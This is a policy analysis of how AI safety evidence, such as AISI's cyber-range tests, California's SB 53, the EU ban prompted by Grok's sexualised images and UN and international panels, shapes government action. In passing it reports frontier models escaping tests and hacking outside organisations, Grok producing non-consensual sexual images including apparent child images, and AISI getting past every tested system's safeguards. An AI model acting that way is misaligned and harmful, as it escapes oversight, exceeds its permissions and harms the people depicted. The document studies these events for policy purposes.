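The NCSC published its advice, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on 1 December, the same day AISI published its results. The title, and Help Net Security's description of the post as a companion to AISI's report, clearly show that AISI's test prompted the post. The NCSC could respond this quickly because it had advised AISI on the network and didn't have to wait for the report.

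It is harder to say how much the test changed the advice, because the NCSC had already given similar advice on 24 November, in eight recommendations about ARTEX and other tools that use AI agents to look for weaknesses in networks. Security testers built these tools for legitimate work, but criminals have adopted them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists all eight recommendations. Like the advice a week later, they include finding out which systems face the internet, shielding those that don't need to be exposed, fixing vulnerabilities and watching for attacks.

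The December post adds that organisations should fix vulnerabilities within hours and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Both points follow naturally from a test in which models did something new, so Zero Energy may well have led to them. The NCSC would probably have given most of the other advice anyway.

The government had used AISI's findings in this way before. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* describes a letter that cited AISI's finding that frontier models were improving faster than before, and recommended the same precautions as for ordinary cyber-attacks. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in August, after models had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations, the NCSC's chief technology officer called for strong safeguards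 and real-time oversight.

Nobody has yet shown that organisations changed anything because of the December post, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses, which suggests that not everyone had followed the earlier advice. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports that MPs also think the country is unprepared for future threats.

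A local council usually knows when its server is old, but it may lack the money to replace it, and a test result doesn't provide any. The government's latest Budget may help more. According to 10 Downing Street, it included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement doesn't link that sum to any particular test.

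### California's expert report and SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He said AI regulation should rest on empirical evidence and asked three academics to lead a report on how the state should govern AI. The final version, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared on 17 June 2025. It sets out eight principles based on "trust but verify" and takes no position on any bill.

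Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. In this case the working group's influence is well documented. The law's opening findings credit the governor's working group with sound principles for AI policy, and Wiener presented his July 2025 amendments as a way to put its recommendations into law. The table compares the group's report with the law.

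| What the report favoured | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Developers publish more about their safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model |
| A system for reporting harmful events | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included |
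| Outside evaluation, with a safe harbour for evaluators | No compulsory audit and no safe harbour |
| Thresholds that suit the purpose of each rule and can change | The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, and has officials review the definitions every year |

The report can't be credited with every matching provision, because Wiener's bill already protected whistleblowers before the working group published its draft in March 2025. The report's influence is much clearer on the duties to publish and report, which were added in July, after the final version.

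A US Senate vote could also explain the timing of the July amendments. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. If the ban had passed, a stronger SB 53 might have been pointless.

California might have passed such a law without the report, since Wiener might have tried again anyway. But the report probably made it easier for Newsom to sign, because he had vetoed the first bill partly for lack of evidence and could now point to evidence he had requested. A university team that sends a report to a governor who hasn't asked for one can't expect the same result.

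The July version of the bill also required annual audits by outside auditors from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The most likely reason is that developers objected, though this too is an inference. Without the audits, the law gives the public more information from developers but few new ways to check it.

### AI-made sexual images and the EU ban

In the last days of 2025, people began asking the chatbot Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and Grok posted the results on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

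The images led X to restrict Grok's image tool in stages during the first half of January 2026, and led the European Commission to open an investigation on 26 January under the EU's existing law on online platforms. The EU then banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies only from 2 December 2026, more than 11 months after the images began to spread.

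The ban is part of a law that amends the AI Act. The Commission proposed this law in November 2025, without the ban, to simplify the Act and delay some of its duties. The European Parliament and the member states added the ban after the Grok images appeared, and members of the Parliament cited Grok when they called for a ban.

The influence of any particular study is much less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its estimate on 22 January, after X had restricted the tool, so it can't have caused those restrictions. It may have strengthened the case for the ban, but legislators had also seen news reports and heard from victims, and could look at the images themselves. We can't tell from their votes which of these persuaded them.

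The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, had published evidence on AI-made ones since 2023. By early 2026 there was also a public scandal, and a bill on AI was already going through the Parliament, so legislators could add a few paragraphs to it instead of starting a new law. Bommasani and colleagues call such an opportunity an open policy window. A civil society group can't create one alone, but it can prepare its evidence in advance.

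### Britain's missing frontier AI law

By December 2025 AISI's testers had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested. This is strong evidence, because it covers many models over two years and developers can't easily dispute jailbreaks they can reproduce. The results led developers to make repairs, but not to a British law requiring frontier models' safeguards to meet any standard, although ministers had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models.

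The Labour Party made the promise in its 2024 election manifesto. More than two years later, 10 Downing Street announced a cyber security bill, an action plan and several reviews, but no bill on frontier AI.

Politics probably explains much of the delay. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration. The government also wanted American companies to invest in Britain. This explanation remains an inference, because the Guardian relied on unnamed sources and no minister has publicly given it as the reason.

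Until Anthropic withheld a model from AISI in September 2026, ministers could also argue that voluntary cooperation was working.

The kind of evidence also mattered. AISI had shown that a determined expert could defeat the safeguards, but not that anyone had been harmed as a result. It didn't ask for a law either, which helps the institute look impartial but also lets ministers welcome a finding without responding to a proposal.

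The visible attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, prompted government action much faster than AISI's two years of careful tests. Within days, Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The government also promised to review whether the cyber security bill should cover its own services. Yet the evidence about AI's role in the attack was weaker than AISI's test results. Investigators were still at work, and Burnham said only that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools.

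### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Companies hold much of the evidence needed for AI policy, and some of the feared harms have never happened. A government that waits for proof before acting may therefore wait a long time, but if it acts sooner, it may burden a useful technology for no benefit.

Bommasani and colleagues define evidence for AI policy broadly. Evidence-based policy in medicine has often given priority to randomised trials, but they consider the science of AI too immature for this and would also accept modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons. They want policy to produce evidence too, for example by requiring companies to disclose more and report incidents. In their view, each intervention should balance the technology's benefits against its material risks.

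Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments systematically neglect some risks when they demand a high standard of evidence. Companies can choose what to disclose, researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and harms without precedent leave no record. They compare this demand for evidence to the calls for more research that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries made while resisting regulation.

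The two sides agree on most of what governments should do first. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also want outside assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that such rules need little prior proof, because their purpose is to find out how serious the risks are. For example, it would be circular to reject an incident-reporting system because there are too few incident reports.

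The California report and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell differ more over what to do before the evidence arrives. Suppose a regulator wants to delay a model's release because it might help criminals attack hospitals, but only the developer has the data that would settle the question. Under the California report's approach, the regulator would weigh the likely benefits and harms using whatever evidence it could get, including simulations. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell would warn that the developer benefits while the question remains open, so it has little reason to settle it. Both concerns are reasonable, and the regulator could address them by requiring the developer to provide the data before releasing the model.

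The NCSC's advice is consistent with both positions. The evidence came from one simulated network, but the advice placed no burden on developers, so no company had a strong reason to demand more proof. The advice would also help organisations even if the danger turned out to be smaller than it looked. However, AISI needed OpenAI's permission to test the models, so a company still controlled whether the evidence could be produced.

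California's experience partly supports each side. SB 53, which the report helped to shape, is the kind of evidence-producing law that both want. But the demand for evidence came with a year's delay, during which the state had no frontier AI law, and the law that followed was weaker than the one Newsom had vetoed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell could fairly call that a drawback of asking for more evidence. A supporter of the report could reply that the realistic alternative to a weaker law was a second veto.

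The European case, in which evidence from outsiders helped to produce a ban within a year, supports the view that governments respond more readily to visible harms. It does not refute the warning about delay, because Grok had posted the images in public, where outsiders could see them. If it had sent them only to the users who asked for them, X would have held nearly all the evidence. The same EU law also postponed duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, whose errors are much harder for outsiders to see. A person rejected by such a system may not know that it made a mistake.

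The British government had all of a public institute's evidence about weak safeguards, so developers' control of information can't explain the delay in passing a law, at least before September 2026. Britain's lack of a law therefore supports the warning less than it first appears to. Better evidence doesn't help much if ministers have other reasons not to act.

AISI said in its letter that signs of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement might appear only after the process had begun, as reported by UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If so, a government that waits for those signs will act too late. But somebody could make the same argument about almost any imagined danger, so it can't justify every precaution. It is a good reason to demand information and access now, but a weaker reason for an immediate ban.

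### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Even perfect evidence can't tell a government how much risk to accept. Suppose researchers find that a model raises an unskilled thief's chance of breaking into a benefits agency from 30% to 60%. If ten thieves try each year and a successful break-in costs £2 million, the model causes about three extra break-ins and £6 million of damage a year. Suppose that withholding the model would cost businesses and public services £20 million a year in lost benefits. (All these figures are invented.)

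On these figures, releasing the model looks better. But the businesses gain, while benefit claimants may be unable to pay their rent after an attack. The estimate of ten thieves could also be far too low. With 100, the damage would be £60 million. Two ministers could accept every figure and still disagree, because one cares more about the claimants or is less willing to risk the number of thieves being higher.

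Researchers can estimate the 60%, the police and the NCSC can estimate how many people will try, and economists can estimate the costs, but none of them has special authority to decide that claimants should bear the risk so that businesses can benefit. The public is divided on AI too. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% felt worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% felt optimistic or excited.

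Developers currently make most of these decisions, although they profit from a release and bear only part of the damage. The case for elected governments is that voters can remove them. Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". The Commons business committee's proposal would also leave the decision to ministers.

Ministers may give too much weight to investment before the next election, or to a frightening headline. They also have no mandate from people in other countries who could be harmed by a model released in Britain or the United States. Parliament could limit the influence of investment and headlines by making ministers publish their threshold and reasons before they see a particular model's test results. Ministers would then find it harder to change the threshold for a favoured company.

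Britain has done something like this for industrial safety. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive published the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so people who disagree know which figures they are disputing. As a rule, it treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industrial site should impose on a member of the public, and a 1 in a million chance as broadly acceptable.

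Nobody can yet calculate an equivalent figure for a frontier model, because there are no long records of failures like those for machinery. Ministers could instead set limits on what a model may do. For example, they could bar developers from releasing a model that lets most novices break into a typical public agency, unless its safeguards survive a set period of expert attack. Researchers would then have a definite limit to test models against.

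Advice and judgement are never fully separate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgement whenever they decide that the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim, because how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly want more certainty that a medicine contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no faults. AISI makes a similar judgement when it decides whether to warn the Prime Minister about something it considers highly uncertain.

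Researchers can't avoid judging how serious a risk is, but they can show where they made that judgement. A report could give the estimate of the risk and its uncertainty, then explain separately why the researchers think the risk warrants a warning. A minister who disagreed with the warning would still have the estimate, and would have to explain to Parliament why she had decided to accept the risk.

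## How does the evidence reach international policy discussions?

Evidence about frontier AI reaches diplomats mainly through a network of government institutes, the International AI Safety Report, a scientific panel at the United Nations, and agreements among researchers. None of these can require a government or company to act. They differ in who chooses the experts and whether governments can change what the experts write.

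| Channel | Who set it up | Who writes the text | Can governments change it? | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national institutes | Nine countries and the EU, in 2024 | The institutes' own staff | Yes, since their employees write it | Joint tests and guidance for evaluators |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit, in 2023 | Independent experts under a chair | No, but their nominees can comment | A yearly review of research, with shorter updates |
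| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, in 2025 | 40 experts whom the Assembly appoints | They have no formal power to | A yearly report to governments |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government and a group of researchers, in 2025 | More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff | They have no formal power to, though Singaporean officials help run it | A list of research priorities |

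### The network of national institutes

The institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. It still has its ten founding members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, according to the UK government.

Besides testing models together, members write guidance. They completed their first document on good practice around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, keep two tests comparable and bring out a model's full ability, as well as what to record. The guidance is voluntary, but if a Japanese team and a British team both followed it, a ministry in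 Ottawa could compare their tests more easily.

American officials have had considerable influence on this work. The guidance builds on a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of the American institute. NIST (2026) also announced that its institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Members therefore act as both technical experts and national representatives. This dual role matters little when they advise evaluators on keeping logs, but it would matter much more if they had to agree that an American model was too dangerous to release.

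### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the participating governments and organisations nominate its advisory panel. According to the report, the independent experts who write it have full discretion over its content, so a government can argue against a paragraph but can't delete it.

FoxxeLabs' *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews existing research on what models can do, what could go wrong and how to prevent it, rather than testing models directly. According to the report, 29 countries contributed, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A government would find it hard to dismiss the report as one country's opinion.

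Governments can still ignore the report. The first full edition came out shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which the French government had refocused on investment. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, discussion of the report took place in a back room, while participants used hotels around the city to present work on new security threats.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

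In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Fudan University, the panel turns scattered research into a shared factual basis, and governments discuss policy at the Dialogue.

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the panel's 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The United Nations says the members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Governments therefore control who joins the panel but don't approve what it writes. Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and excludes military uses of AI. This exclusion is awkward for work on cyber misuse, because criminals and armed forces can use the same models.

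The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to IISD (2026), the panel warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Guterres himself drew the political conclusion, telling governments "Do not wait" in remarks published by the United Nations (2026).

Governments heard the panel's findings at the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. They next meet in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so they will discuss AISI's Zero Energy result there at least five months after its publication. The Dialogue's advantage is that every UN member can take part, whereas the institutes' network has one African member and none from Latin America.

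### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers disappointed by the Paris summit met in Singapore in April 2025 and agreed on a first list of research priorities. Bengio said of it, "The Americans and the Chinese agree" (The Star, *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust*, 2025).

A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote it with another lead writer and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Four of the 14 people on the steering committee work at universities or laboratories in Beijing or Shanghai.

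Everyone took part as an individual, so a Chinese professor could agree with an American one without committing either government. Agreement is also easier because it concerns what to study. For example, a company and its critics can both ask for harder tests of cyber capability while disagreeing about who should see the results.

Researchers don't run the process alone. Singapore's government organised the meeting, and officials from its Infocomm Media Development Authority sit on the steering committee and in the secretariat. The committee also includes an employee of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The text is still somewhat critical of the industry. It says existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to use them.

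These channels share people as well as evidence. Bengio sits on the Singapore steering committee, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. His involvement probably helps keep the documents consistent, but the same warning in all three shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

### From a cyber test to a declaration

The July 2026 white paper by the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA repeated AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It explained what AISI had measured and mentioned the earlier, slower estimate. But it left out the margin of error, the success rate behind the estimate and the token limit, which affects how steep the trend looks.

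The white paper also credits the estimate to "national AI safety and security institutes", although the source it cites comes from AISI alone. A reader could easily think that several institutes had measured the trend separately and agreed.

The summary of the Singapore Consensus, also from July, uses another measure of cyber capability. Casper and Mindermann report that new models increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. The summary doesn't name the software or give the original number, so readers can't tell whether the count rose from 2 to 22 or from 200 to 2,200, which would be much more alarming. The figure also reflects how much effort people put into searching, so it can't confirm AISI's estimate of what models do unaided.

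The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report left open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, a question that matters to ministers. But it came out in February, two months before a model first completed The Last Ones, AISI's earlier cyber range.

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the text of which appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The text proposes a common framework for evaluating models, with a focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It doesn't cover how fast cyber capability is growing, how certain that is, or whether defenders might gain as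 much as attackers.

AISI's estimate may not have influenced the declaration. The text cites no test, and its drafters had other reasons to mention cyber misuse, since AI agents had broken into outside organisations that summer.

Leaving out the figure was partly sensible. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of tasks that models could complete would have almost quadrupled in the nine months before the meeting, and the estimate itself might have changed again. But without any figure, a government can't tell from the declaration whether the problem has grown since November, or what level of capability should make it act. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's complaint that the Call was too weak, and notes that the Call sets no shared risk limits.

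The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository. This could solve much of the problem, because later declarations could refer to the repository's latest figures instead of printing a figure that soon goes out of date. However, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor penalties in the French government's announcement.

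The commitment to outside testing is also weak. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where this is "appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now chooses its own evaluators could reasonably claim that it already complies.

Even the list of signatories is uncertain. The Government of the Netherlands names nine countries, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone all appear in the attendee list that ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) took from a French statement. The Dutch government may have counted attendees as signatories, or the three countries may have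 signed later, since the Call remains open.

### INTAiC and its promised roadmap

The Paris Peace Forum set up the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) to bring technical evidence on cyber misuse to diplomats. In one of its two strands of work, participants collect evidence of how people are misusing AI in real attacks. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) says in a white paper that this kind of reporting has lagged behind research on what models can do.

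The other strand concerns research on attacks that haven't happened yet. The Forum and CeSIA consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, beginning with a roundtable in Paris in February 2026. The two organisations were to turn the results into a roadmap showing where research on AI and cyberattacks should concentrate. Both researchers and funders would have to agree to the roadmap, so that its priorities had some chance of being funded. The Singapore Consensus involves no agreement with funders.

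The Paris Peace Forum promised to present the roadmap at its annual meeting on 10 and 11 November 2026. Its *Bridging the evidence gap on AI misuse in cyberspace* promised a first AI-Cyber Threat Index for the same event. It is unclear whether either appeared. No public version of either is easy to find, but the Forum may have shown them only to participants.

INTAiC's organisers time their publications to match the diplomatic calendar. In July, for example, they and the French foreign ministry held a side event at the first session of a new United Nations forum on cybersecurity, according to a UN transcript. Diplomats are more likely to read a well-timed finding while they can still use it. Work that misses a meeting may have to wait months for the next one.

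### Britain's G20 plans and American opposition

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to make AI its main subject. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for developing frontier AI, according to LBC. At the Paris meeting he also offered other governments AISI's expertise.

The G20 is a sensible place to present the evidence because its members include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and the African Union, which represents many countries with no institute of their own. But the G20 works by consensus, so one government can block a joint text, and President Trump has said he will resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence".

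His administration has mostly acted accordingly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States didn't sign the declaration. It also didn't join a 21 September statement by 22 nations calling for common standards and the sharing of reports on serious incidents. These nations want to explore an international institution that would set standards, allow them to be verified and convene states when models reach dangerous capability levels. According to *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026), China, India, Japan, Britain and France didn't join the statement either.

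A reasonable argument for the American position is that global limits would apply to American companies, while inspectors might find it hard to check whether Chinese companies were complying. A country that obeyed the limits could then fall behind one that only claimed to. This argument is much weaker against a common format for test reports, which wouldn't stop anyone from building anything. The United States already helps write technical guidance of that kind through the institutes' network.

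Burnham would therefore have a better chance with rules on reporting tests and incidents than with limits on models. Even friendly governments may not accept a single set of standards. Libnanews reported that after the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on assessing risks but said states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Britain also has to be careful with Washington, since AISI's access to American models was in doubt only weeks before the meeting.

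### States without frontier developers

Most countries depend on foreign developers for evidence about AI's dangers, as does the EU, despite its size and legal powers. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the European Commission acknowledged in July 2026 that most external testing of advanced models happens outside the EU. The Commission plans measures in case a developer or foreign government withdraws access. Having domestic developers doesn't fully solve the problem. CyberScoop reports concerns that American agencies relied too much on AI companies to explain the technology to them.

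Foreign tests can also miss local dangers. Suppose Kenyan officials want to know whether a chatbot will help a fraudster write convincing messages in Kiswahili to steal mobile money. They would learn little from a British test that used English requests about bank fraud, because the model may refuse a request in English but accept it in Kiswahili, and the testers may not know how mobile-money fraud works. One respondent to INTAiC's consultation complained that benchmarks centred on English and richer countries "systematically under-measure risks elsewhere". The strength of safeguards varied between languages in the institutes' joint tests, which supports part of this complaint.

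Kenya could run this test itself. Its officials would need native speakers, fraud investigators, an ordinary account and free software such as Inspect, but they would not need access to the model before its release. They could also test the local products that companies build on foreign models, as Singapore's institute explains in its advice for the network. Advice from France's institute, INESIA, would also help a small team. According to the AI Security Institute, INESIA recommends first working out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with cheap tests and going further only if they find something.

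Other questions are much harder for such a country to investigate alone. To find out whether a model could break into Kenya's payment network, the officials would need a version of the model without safeguards, people who can build a cyber range, and the developer's cooperation.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposed an African AI safety institute, an early-warning system with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum at the African Union. At the time no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya's government belonged to the network. An African institute could study the Kiswahili fraud question well, but it might have little independence if it relied on foreign donors and companies' free credits, as Adan and colleagues found with the African evaluation projects they studied.

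A joint laboratory would cost each country less. If 20 countries divided AISI's yearly budget of £66 million equally, each would pay £3.3 million. Developers might also take a joint laboratory more seriously, because a company has less reason to ignore 20 markets than one. Southeast Asian governments moved towards this kind of cooperation in October 2025, when they agreed to set up a regional AI safety network. The EU plans its own evaluation capacity and a secure platform for cybersecurity tests.

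A shared laboratory creates disputes that a national one avoids, because its members would have to agree on whose questions to study first and on who can see findings that other governments could use for spying. It could share the results of tests on safeguards and languages with all members, but give the details of attacks only to the agencies that protect each country's networks. The host country would still have to accept that it couldn't see everything first.

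Guterres promised in July to propose ways to help countries build their own capacity. More expertise would also make international discussions fairer, because a delegate who has only another country's test report can't easily question how the testers chose the languages or threats. IPS (2026) reports the UN panel's warning that countries without scientific evidence to inform their policies will be at a greater disadvantage.

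### The comparison with climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, is the obvious model for these efforts. Like the UN's AI panel, it reviews existing research rather than doing its own. Governments nominate scientists, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses the authors, who write a long report and a short summary. Representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary line by line, but the authors can reject a change that contradicts the full report.

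In 2014 governments used this power to remove charts from one summary that showed how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. The charts stayed in the full report, but fewer ministers read that. But a government that has approved every line can't easily dismiss the findings later. Governments haven't approved the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's report in this way, so they can more easily welcome these reports without acting on them.

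The main drawback of the IPCC's procedure is that a full assessment takes five to seven years. If a similar panel on AI had begun a six-year assessment in December 2020, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, it would be finishing now. Its authors would have had to rewrite most of the chapter on cyberattacks in the last few months. Climate findings also change, but the basic relationship between carbon dioxide and temperature stays the same, while findings about AI can change with each new product.

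Governments could spend a year or more agreeing on matters that change slowly, such as what a test report must contain and which kinds of capability should lead to an emergency meeting. Institutes could then publish new figures in the agreed format whenever they tested a model, without asking governments to approve each one. The International AI Safety Report already has short updates between editions, though these have no more formal backing than the full report.

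Even a much faster procedure wouldn't give the experts the data they need. Climate scientists can compare temperature records from many countries' weather stations and satellites, but much of the evidence on frontier models belongs to a few companies, and some of the rest is in classified reports or private briefings. The UN panel can't demand any of it. If a developer's internal tests showed that its next model could attack industrial equipment, while the published tests covered only office networks, all 40 members could agree on a careful summary of the published research and still give governments the wrong impression.

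The IPCC's way of describing uncertainty would be easier to copy. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. The reports also describe how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. AISI told Burnham that it was "highly uncertain" about its warning that AI could outpace human control, but another institute might use the same words for a different degree of doubt. With a common scale, a diplomat could leave AISI's figures out of a declaration and still tell readers how confident the institute was.
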